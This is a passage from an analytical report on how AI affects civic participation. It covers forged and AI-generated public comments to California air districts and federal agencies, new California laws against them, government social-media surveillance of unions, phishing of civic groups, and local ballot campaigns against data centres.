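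Even that range assumes that the five people who replied were like the 167 who did not. They may well have been different, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to answer. Even if only 17 of the 172 people (about 10%) had not sent their emails, staff could have got the same result, with replies from three of those 17 and two of the 155 genuine senders. The bias could also run the other way, since an invented person can't reply. Without any assumption about the people who stayed silent, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were false, and even the three denials could be mistaken, because someone who clicked a button on an advertisement months earlier may have forgotten it.

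The district contacted enough people, since replies from all 172 would have given a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, but it needed a better way to reach them, such as repeated phone calls. The district rightly said the replies did not support a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. It told Planning Magazine, for the article *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that a review of language patterns and technical data had already raised doubts.

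Later accounts were less careful. In a letter supporting a state bill, associations of California cities and counties wrote that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of them. But only three people had said they were unaware of the emails, and CiviClick had denied using AI.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Unnamed people inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which normally gets no more than a handful of comments on an agenda item. Klink said in a sponsored article about the campaign that the volume had made a "massive difference", but he had a strong incentive to exaggerate there. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether the emails had affected the vote.

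The board was under a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump, had warned the board that he would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring. The emails could have decided the result by changing just two members' votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

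The emails were also a poor guide to public opinion, even if all of them were genuine. Twenty thousand people are about one in 850 residents of the district, and Klink's campaign had chosen whom to contact.

### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

A similar campaign around San Francisco involved far fewer messages. The Bay Area Air District was considering how to implement rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the emails the district received came from a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. The Sierra Club (2026), which supports stricter rules, identified the software as Speak4 and the campaign's organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, which the council backs.

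The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." At ten minutes each, an official could read all 85 emails in about two working days, so the agency's problem was false identity rather than volume.

Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, according to lobbying records that Green obtained. The donation does not show that Chevron paid for the emails, because Takemura dates them to 2025 and the council did not answer Green's question about the money's purpose.

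In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year. The board decided on May 13 to move forward, according to *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), a statement by Evergreen Action, which supports the rule. By then the Chronicle's findings had been public for about two months. The South Coast board had voted eight months before the newspaper investigation appeared, so it had no such warning.

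California legislators asked the state's attorney general to investigate both campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. Ohio regulators have done little about apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

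### False comments before chatbots

The largest known case happened in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and received a record 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The Assembly Elections Committee's *AB 1736* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, summarises where the fake comments came from.

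Contractors working for the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million comments, using real people's identities without their knowledge or consent. The investigation found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but the campaign's organisers largely ignored clear warning signs. A 19-year-old college student in California used software to invent names and addresses for another 7.7 million comments. An unidentified person filed 1.6 million more under fictitious names.

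Even without a language model, a database of names and a simple program were enough to flood a federal agency with comments, though much of the text was repetitive. Language models make it easy to write a different letter for each name, so officials can no longer find a campaign just by looking for identical wording.

By 2020, language models could already write emails that many legislators' offices would answer. That year, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote some of the emails, and students wrote the rest. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) reports that legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of GPT-3's. A campaign using GPT-3 could therefore get as many answers by sending about an eighth more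 emails. An answer is often just a courtesy from a staff member, so the experiment doesn't show that the emails affected anyone's vote. GPT-3 is also very old now, and today's models would probably do at least as well as the students.

The federal government has been slow to respond. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* recounts that a 2019 Senate staff report criticised agencies for lacking policies on such comments. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, made recommendations. President Biden then directed officials to consider new guidance or tools, according to *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (Revesz 2024). In October 2026, nine years after the false FCC comments, ACUS was again asking the public how agencies should process comments.

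ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* distinguishes the three kinds of comment in its title. A church that gets 5,000 members to sign the same letter has sent mass comments, and all of them may be sincere. A farmer who asks a chatbot to draft an objection has sent a computer-generated comment that is still his own. A forged letter is falsely attributed even if a person wrote every word. Of the three, only false attribution is always dishonest, and finding that a comment was written by AI does not show whether it was forged.

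### How one person could add 999,999 comments

In July 2026 Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad showed that someone could fake a large public response without writing any letters. People who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, had to say whether the file contained comments from more than one person or organisation. If they answered yes, they could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total it displayed.

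In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), Marcum and Haddad describe testing this on a proposal about public land that had received 310 comments. They submitted one comment that claimed to represent 999,999 people, and by the next day the total was over a million. The title refers to a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposal to change the rules for federal grants, on which news outlets had reported about 500,000 comments. AIP, a physics organisation that publishes science policy news, gave the figure as 496,769.

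The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question on September 4, 2026. Six days later it relabelled the total to make clear that it includes unpublished comments. But it did not correct the old totals, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026), *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*.

| Proposal | Comments "received" | Comments posted | Likely reason for the gap |
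|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated entries |
| Public land planning | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' own test |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated entry |
| Clean water rule | 121,798 | 2,095 | The agency posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones |

The clean water rule shows why a gap does not prove cheating. Marcum and Haddad found that the two figures were close for most proposed rules in a random sample of 300.

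The inflated comment total for the grant rules also did not reverse the apparent balance of opinion. An analysis cited by AIP found that about 95% of the comments published by July opposed the proposal and 1% supported it. Very large numbers of real people had written to oppose the proposal, and the false total gave its defenders an easy way to dismiss them.

The old question served a legitimate purpose by letting an organisation submit its members' comments in one file. A researcher replying to Marcum and Haddad's post had checked bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 and found that established organisations had not inflated their numbers, since they had reputations to protect. He suggested allowing only official organisations to submit comments in bulk, perhaps after they give a tax number. Without bulk submission, campaigns will ask a million supporters to write separately, which makes more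 work for everyone.

### California's two new laws

California passed two laws on false comments in 2026. Neither text sets a starting date, so both should take effect on January 1, 2027.

A 1974 law barred lobbyists, and later lobbying firms, from creating a "fictitious appearance" of public support or opposition, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or of a real person who had not consented. Governor Newsom signed AB 1736 on July 13. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), extends these bans to the companies and groups that employ lobbyists. Breaking them is a misdemeanour, whatever technology the offender uses.

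The Elections Committee's analysis found only one case of the ban being enforced, in which a firm and a lobbyist paid a $2,000 fine in 2012 for a message from a coalition that did not exist. The 1974 law also does not cover lobbying of city, county or other local agencies. Air districts are regional bodies, so AB 1736 may not apply to emails like the ones in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The governor signed SB 1159 on September 30. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems, autonomous agents and robots do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and environmental review. A separate section, which sets no penalty of its own, forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being contacted a government agency.

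People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A tenant with poor eyesight could have an agent read a planning notice aloud, draft an objection and file it. If the same agent objected to every building application in the county, the tenant would probably lose that protection.

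Many cases will be harder to judge, because the law does not say how much participation is ordinary. Most people never write to an agency, while a few speak on every item at every council meeting. The clause also protects only a "natural person", so it is unclear how much AI help a newspaper or a tenants' association can use.

The two laws may leave a gap. If CiviClick really did not use AI in Los Angeles, SB 1159's ban on false representation would not cover a similar campaign, even if some of the names were forged. AB 1736 would cover forgery without AI, but perhaps not in comments to an air district. Other laws against giving false documents to public agencies might still apply.

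### Who decides that a comment came from a machine?

Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to public records, opposed SB 1159. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) sets out their objections. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people. To decide accurately, they would have to investigate the commenters, although California's open meetings law lets people comment on local matters under an alias.

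The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could label an inconvenient critic an AI and ignore that person's comment or records request. It gave the example of researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. Both groups pointed out that agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad.

The committee's staff also had doubts. They could not say exactly what the bill would change, because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The bill's author then agreed to add the clause protecting people's own use of AI and the ban on false representation. These amendments partly addressed the objection, since a disabled person who uses AI to comment now has explicit protection. But they included no method for officials to identify machine-written comments and no way for a wrongly rejected commenter to appeal.

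SB 1159 lets agencies use verification tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. These tools detect AI-made audio, images and video, according to the committee's description in June. They might identify an AI-generated witness at an online hearing, but they would not help an agency check 20,000 emails. Even a tool that reliably detected AI text would flag a tenant with poor eyesight who used AI to write a comment, as well as someone who forged comments.

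### Identity checks

The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal and human verification for every submission. A simple version would send a link to the email address on each comment and count the comment only after someone clicked the link. This would have helped the Bay Area residents whose names appeared on emails they had not sent, but only if the campaign had also supplied their real email addresses. Someone who controlled thousands of email accounts could still have an AI agent click all the links. Proof of personhood would be harder to cheat, but it would exclude residents who have no credential.

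Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, favours asking residents only for a ZIP code because people worry about leaks of their data. Residents give up little privacy this way, but a forger can easily use software to fill in a plausible ZIP code.

Agencies could protect most people's privacy by checking only a random sample of senders in a large campaign. If a tenth of the campaign's emails were false, checking 30 randomly chosen senders would reveal at least one false email about 96% of the time, provided everyone answered honestly. Staff could keep phoning those 30 people until they had reached nearly all of them, then ask the organiser for records of consent if anyone denied writing. This would take a few days, and the other senders would not have to prove anything.

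### Judging comments by their arguments

An agency that looks only at arguments has less need to know who sent them. American federal agencies are already supposed to work much like this. They must consider and respond to significant comments, but the law does not require them to consider how many they receive (Marcum and Paine, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, 2026). If 20,000 emails contain eight arguments, the agency needs eight good answers. Software can help by grouping emails that make the same point in different words.

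The number of people who comment does seem to matter. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's study of pressure campaigns, reports that agencies were more likely to address concerns about fairness when more people raised them. That may be partly because widely shared concerns are often better founded. Numbers probably matter even more to a body like the South Coast board, which includes elected politicians. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, asked in Planning Magazine how he would know "what really matters to the public" once AI makes commenting effortless.

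AI can also produce arguments in bulk. British councils are supposed to decide building applications on planning grounds, such as traffic or loss of light, rather than by counting objections. A couple in Kent, Hannah and Paul George, created a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. According to a Guardian report from November 2025 that the California committee quotes, the service scans an application for possible grounds for objection and ranks them by likely impact. It then produces letters, speeches for the planning committee and videos to influence councillors.

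Residents can use Objector without forging comments. It gives them some of the help that a developer gets from a planning consultant, which is useful when a resident has a good objection but doesn't know the legal term for it. Experts told the Guardian that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. That could happen even if every objection came from a real neighbour, because each new argument takes time to check. Councils could use AI to check them faster, but a planning officer would still have to decide whether each argument had merit.

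### Asking a random sample

A random sample is the best of these methods for finding out what the public wants, because the agency chooses whom to ask and campaigns can't add people. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents all answered, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure for the district. But many people ignore surveys, so a poll can have the same bias as the South Coast staff's five replies. Pollsters reduce this bias by contacting people repeatedly and adjusting for groups that answer less often.

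People in a random sample may also know very little about the subject. Most residents have never compared the running costs of a heat pump and a gas furnace, and their answers may depend on how the question describes the price. A citizens' assembly gives a random group time to learn about an issue first, but it costs much more than a poll.

A poll is also a bad way to discover facts that only a few people know. A plumber might explain that heat pump water heaters won't fit in the cupboards of a common type of flat, and a poll of 1,000 people could easily miss him. Agencies therefore still need open comments for information, even if they stop using them to measure opinion. A good poll would have cost the South Coast district very little compared with the $25 billion in health savings it expected from the rules, but the expense would be much harder to justify for an application to convert a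 single building in Kent.

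## Surveillance of civic groups and cyberattacks on them

When a government monitors civic groups to learn who belongs to them and what they say, members may leave or stop speaking out. Such surveillance used to require an enormous number of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in the country.

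### How AI removes the limit on staff

Social media replaced much of the work of informers, because people now publish their own opinions, but somebody still had to read the posts. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, completed 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 financial year, according to the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by three unions, UAW, CWA and AFT. At least 55 million people hold American visas, and checking each of them once at that rate would take about 4,400 years.

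Suppose an official needs an hour to read one person's posts. Reading the posts of 55 million people would take about 30,000 officials a year. If software did it for ten cents a person, it would cost $5.5 million, and the software could start again the next day. If it flagged 1% of them, about 300 officials could read the posts of those 550,000 people within a year. Many of those people would have done nothing the government was looking for.

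Some surveillance tools are already cheap. The complaint lists a State Department contract for $48,500 and an immigration enforcement contract for $90,354, both for ShadowDragon software that searches more than 100 social networks. Language models have also made it much cheaper to judge the opinions in someone's accounts, which is a different task from finding the accounts.

### Why people fall silent

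A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences, even if nothing has happened to them. For example, a doctoral student from abroad might think that sharing her union's post carries a one in 1,000 chance of losing her visa. If she would pay $300,000 to avoid being sent home, the risk is as bad for her as a $300 fine. One more share does little for the union and almost nothing for her, which is much the same reason Olson's farmers had little incentive to pay their dues. She also risks deportation, so she doesn't post.

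The government therefore doesn't have to punish many people. Vague rules strengthen the effect, because people avoid anything that might count against them. In another case, a senior State Department official testified that he could not remember "a concrete piece of guidance" to his staff on what counted as antisemitism.

The best evidence of lasting damage comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of administrative district borders, because each district's Stasi office differed in how heavily it recruited informers. In counties that had more informers, people trusted one another and public institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone. Informers also ruined careers and friendships, so the study measures more than the effect of fear of being watched.

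Jonathon Penney (2016) found that readers opened Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, though these readers mostly had nothing to fear. But reading an article alone is different from joining a group, and people sometimes respond to repression by organising, as in the research that Rogers cites.

### Three unions against the US government

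The United Auto Workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security in October 2025. The unions allege that the departments search the online speech of non-citizens living lawfully in the United States for opinions the government dislikes, including criticism of the Trump administration and support for Palestinians. They also allege that the departments threaten to use immigration decisions to punish people who express such opinions. The unions' lawyers come from Muslim Advocates, a Yale Law School clinic and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

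Several parts of the alleged programme are on the public record. In June 2025 the State Department announced that applicants for student and exchange visas would have to make their social media profiles public. Consular officers had already been told, in a cable about visitors to Harvard, to consider whether a private account might suggest evasiveness. In February 2026 the government approved a plan to make applicants for immigration benefits list every account name they had used in five years. It expected the plan to affect about 3.5 million people a year. An EFF lawyer quoted in McGraw Hill's *Unions Sue Trump Administration over Social Media ‘Surveillance’ Program* (2025) said AI let officials review speech on a scale people could not manage alone.

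Each union surveyed its members. The table covers those who already knew about the monitoring.

| Union | Members who knew | Changed their social media activity | Non-citizens among them | Non-citizens who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |

The surveys have the same weakness as the South Coast district's five replies. Just over 1,000 of the UAW's nearly one million active and retired members answered, and frightened members had the most reason to do so. Hundreds of people say they fell silent, but the results can't show what share of all members did.

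Unions are hurt more when members withdraw from the union than when they stop posting about politics, because losing those members reduces the union's bargaining power. Some UAW members stopped contacting their representatives, joining group chats or letting their names appear in minutes. One gave up a leadership role, and the union reported that some supporters had not voted in an official union election for fear of surveillance. At the CWA, 12 of the 126 members had changed or reduced their union activities, fewer than the 41 who had changed what they did on social media. Some UAW members, mostly citizens, became more active.

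### The government's defence

In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, the government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), argued that no single programme exists. They said the unions had combined separate measures by different agencies with some public statements and a handful of arrests. They also said that no member faced an imminent threat, and that the unions had not identified anyone who had lost an immigration benefit because of the social media checks. They argued that under immigration law such disputes belong in other courts, and that giving up posts about Trump or Israel need not stop a union from representing its members at work.

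Clayton and Jude pointed out that 254 of the 471 UAW members who changed their behaviour were citizens, whom the monitoring did not cover. But many members said they were protecting foreign relatives, colleagues or students, which weakens this objection. The government's argument about the programme's size is stronger. The claim that it monitors the social media of all 55 million visa holders is based on news reports that the government says are wrong. In December 2025 the State Department was still extending its checks to new types of visa, which suggests that it was not already checking everyone. The lawyers also said that officials had not used surveillance technology to find the three permanent residents whose cases the complaint describes. If so, well-publicised arrests may have frightened people as much as surveillance software did.

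On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case (EFF, 2026) and ruled that the unions could sue on their own behalf and on their members'. *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) called this the first major ruling in the case. The decision does not settle whether the programme exists as the unions describe it or whether it is lawful. By mid-November, 13 months after the unions sued, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* showed no order limiting the monitoring.

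### Does the law on membership lists apply?

American law has protected membership lists since the civil rights era. In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and a state court ordered the group to produce its records. The NAACP handed over most of them but refused to name its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the association. Members whose names became known had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence, and the Court reasoned that people cannot associate freely in an unpopular group if the state can expose them. Alabama still kept the NAACP from operating in the state until 1964.

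The Court strengthened this protection in 2021, when it struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state. The principle may also help AI watchdog groups subpoenaed by companies they criticise.

However, the 1958 ruling protects a group only from having to hand over its membership list, and software may be able to identify members without one. Someone who follows a union branch's account, appears in photographs of its rallies and shares its steward's posts is probably a member. If officials infer membership from public posts, they don't have to issue an order that a judge could cancel.

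The government cites *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), which concerned the US Army's monitoring of civilian protesters, much of it based on newspapers and public meetings. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that people could not sue merely because knowing the Army was watching discouraged them from speaking. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one.

The demand for account names and public profiles is the unions' strongest link to the NAACP case, because it forces people to disclose something they had kept private. The unions claim this demand violates their rights to associate and to remain anonymous. Their objection to officials reading posts that were already public is harder to base on the 1958 ruling. They also have to show that threats and arrests make their case different from *Laird*. *Unions Say High Court Backs Standing In AI Surveillance Suit* (Smith, 2026) reports that in May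 they cited a new Supreme Court decision about an anti-abortion centre's challenge to a New Jersey subpoena for donor information. Judge Hellerstein's ruling lets the unions make these arguments but does not extend the protection of membership lists to public posts.

### Facial recognition in the Moscow metro

Russian associations have far less protection. The government can label them "foreign agents", and in 2021 a court closed Memorial, the country's best-known human rights group. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a few days later. They had apparently used facial recognition to identify and find him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles.

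The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated Glukhin's privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia was no longer a member of the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, so the ruling gave other protesters little protection.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. In 2022 Moscow police also began using it to stop known activists in the metro on days when protests seemed likely. This comes close to Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that governments would use machines to stop unrest before it exerted any pressure, although the police still needed officers at the station to make the arrests.

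### Why governments single out independent organisations

Governments often fear organisation more than criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors left up a lot of harsh criticism of the government but were much more likely to delete posts about events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government.

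Tunisia and Egypt show what an independent organisation can do once people start to protest. The Tunisian General Labour Union (UGTT), the national trade union federation, had branches throughout the country and had helped win independence from France. Its national leaders often cooperated with President Ben Ali, but many local branches kept some independence. When protests spread in December 2010, local unionists joined them and sheltered protesters in their offices. Regional branches then called general strikes, and Ben Ali fled on January 14, 2011. Two years later, the federation led talks that helped rival parties agree on a constitution and elections. It shared the 2015 Nobel Peace Prize with three other Tunisian organisations.

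In Egypt, the state set up the official union federation in 1957 and filled its leadership with loyalists. Its leaders opposed the 2011 uprising, while many workers went on strike without them. Activists founded an independent federation in Tahrir Square within days, but it had far fewer branches and much less experience than Tunisia's UGTT. The historian Joel Beinin, in *Workers and Thieves* (2015), treats this difference as an important reason why the two uprisings ended differently. Egypt also had a much more powerful army, which took control in July 2013, so the unions cannot explain the whole contrast. The UGTT also could not stop President Kais Saied from suspending Tunisia's parliament in 2021.

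The official Egyptian federation kept its offices and members throughout. A government that controls an organisation's leaders does not need to close it. The UGTT's local branches mattered because Ben Ali controlled them less tightly than the headquarters. Cheap surveillance could make that independence harder to keep, because a government could watch every branch secretary as closely as it once watched the national leaders.

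### Cyberattacks on small organisations

Attackers can also steal information that members never published. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described at least 92 deceptive messages sent to people at seven Egyptian organisations, nearly all of which were facing a government case over foreign funding. Within hours of the arrest of Azza Soliman, a women's rights lawyer, some of her colleagues received what looked like a link to her arrest warrant but opened a page designed to steal their passwords. Citizen Lab did not conclusively identify the attackers.

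Writing a convincing phishing message for each victim used to take time. Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested phishing messages on 101 volunteers. Of those sent messages that AI had researched and written, 54% clicked the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while only 12% of recipients clicked the link in ordinary spam. The study was small and used models that are now old, but a small association can no longer assume that it is too minor for anyone to send its treasurer a tailored message.

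Many civic groups are poorly prepared for cyberattacks. In a 2018 survey by NTEN, an American association for nonprofit technology staff, 59% of organisations gave no regular security training and 68% had no written procedures for an attack. The British government's 2025 survey found that 30% of charities had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, mostly phishing. The real share is probably higher, because a charity with no technical staff may not notice a break-in.

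Small groups can share expertise they could not afford alone. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a free helpline for activists and journalists. Cloudflare's Project Galileo has protected vulnerable groups' websites for free since 2014, mainly against floods of traffic meant to knock them offline. The CyberPeace Institute in Geneva matches charities with volunteers from companies' security teams.

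Groups that use these services still need their own precautions. Passkeys and physical security keys defeat most fake login pages because they work only on the genuine site. Prompt updates and tested backups limit the damage from other attacks. A group can also delete old attendance lists so that thieves can't steal them and, if it does so before any legal demand, so that they can't be subpoenaed. The company or donor behind a free service can withdraw, so a group that relies on one for its website should know how it would manage without it.

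### How well do legal limits work?

Laws can restrict what data governments collect, but they often leave loopholes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. American agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not.

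The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies store and share personal records. Unions have relied on it to challenge access to government databases by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team. EFF reported that a judge let one union's request for an injunction go forward, although not directly under the Privacy Act. In a later ruling, the union again kept its case alive but could not obtain information about how DOGE had used the data, according to Purifoy's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. In another case, the judge expressed "grave" concerns but declined to block access at that stage, according to Democracy Forward's *Judge Expresses Serious Concerns Over Data Privacy and Government Overreach*. Such delays matter more in disputes over data than in most others because a later ruling may not recover every copy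 of the data.

Courts can move faster when someone challenges a specific policy. In July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked an immigration policy aimed at foreign technology researchers while their case continued, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring the case. The unions face a harder task because they first have to prove that several agencies' actions form one programme.

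Encrypted messaging gives groups some protection without waiting for a court to act. Apps such as Signal stop the phone network and the app's owner from reading messages. They don't protect public posts, or messages that a member screenshots and passes on or that spyware reads on a phone. In January 2025 WhatsApp, which also encrypts messages, warned about 90 users that attackers had targeted them with spyware from the Israeli company Paragon. The users included Italian activists who rescue migrants at sea. The Guardian reported that Paragon ended its contract with Italy because the government had broken the contract's terms, which forbid targeting civil society. An Italian parliamentary committee later said that the intelligence services had monitored some of the activists lawfully.

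### Can an AI supplier refuse?

A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026 tested whether a supplier's terms can restrain a much more powerful customer. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and did not allow the department to use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that it had no interest in doing it, and that companies should not decide how the military uses their tools.

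Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He refused to drop the restriction. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which could also lose it business with military contractors. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures in March, finding that they probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

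The department still had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. After criticism, it added a ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In American surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is usually a citizen or permanent resident. If the contract uses the term that way, the ban does not cover foreign students on temporary visas. Student and exchange visitors made up 222 of the 257 non-citizens in the UAW's survey.

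Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the issue and may have helped win the added terms in OpenAI's contract. But a supplier may be unable to see how an agency uses its model on secret networks, and an agency can avoid suppliers' terms by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A law against buying the data would apply whichever model the agency used.

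## Campaign groups that oppose or monitor the AI industry

American residents' groups have recently done better against AI companies than unions have against government surveillance. On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count, which covers ten states. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews of data centres and some other developments.

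Voters approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, as Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). However, nine of the industry's 40 defeats were in non-binding votes, and four came from Wilmington, Ohio, where officials had asked to rezone four pieces of land. In many of the places that voted, people had already organised against a project, so the results can't show how an average town would vote. Opposition in Ohio does seem to extend beyond those places. In an October poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

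### The campaign in Janesville

In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer proposed an $8 billion data centre on the site of a General Motors factory that closed during the 2008 recession. A group called No Janesville Data Center petitioned for a rule requiring residents to vote before the city approves any development on the site costing more than $450 million. The group needed 3,915 signatures, about 15% of the votes cast in the city in the last governor's election. The city clerk certified 3,927 in January 2026, 12 more than required, according to Ballotpedia News.

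The data centre proposal had collapsed by November, so the vote was about who would control the site in future. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer with two other community groups, said many residents thought the city had been slow to respond to their concerns (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). Business groups campaigned against the measure, and opponents put up at least one billboard. News reports give no spending total for either side. The measure passed with 62.82% of the vote.

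There is no sign that AI played much part in campaigns like this one. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people involved in such campaigns, many of whom had never tried to influence local government before. The interviewees used Signal groups, shared Google documents, Facebook pages, yard signs and buckets for cash. AI is not on the long list of tools, although some may have used a chatbot for a task such as drafting a records request and not thought it worth mentioning.

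AI could have saved these groups time. One organiser phoned between 55 and 70 lawyers, often 15 in a row from her car, and left messages for most of them. An AI agent could have found the lawyers and written to all of them in an afternoon. It would have helped less with building trust, which Totoni and colleagues say campaigners usually did in person first. One group admitted people to its Signal chat only if a member knew them personally, which would also keep out most fake accounts.

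### Why residents had so much power

Data centre developers usually need local permission to build. The investment firm HMC StratCap paid $39 million for a site in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, in 2024, according to Techstrong.it. The firm withdrew its proposal after months of protest and said it did not plan to oppose a ban on data centres, as Colorado Boulevard reported in *Data Center Developer Withdraws Monterey Park Proposal* (2026). Residents approved the ban in June 2026 by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another public vote can lift it.

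Fewer than 12,000 people voted in Monterey Park, while the South Coast air district received more than 20,000 emails about gas heaters. The votes carried much more weight because election officials had a list of eligible voters and counted each person once. A company can pay for advertisements in a local election, but it can't add voters as easily as a campaign can add emails. Petition signatures are similar to votes, since a clerk checks them against official records.

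Neighbours can also easily see how a data centre could harm them. Governing reported that the Monterey Park building would have been less than 500 feet from the nearest home. A homeowner who thinks a data centre would take 5% off the value of her $300,000 house would have $15,000 at stake, enough to make it worth spending her evenings collecting signatures even if most of her neighbours stay at home. Olson's theory predicts that such people will organise much more readily than the millions who might each lose a little from a badly tested AI model. According to a report described by Fortune (2026), residents in some places organised before a developer had filed any plans.

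### When the developer has already started

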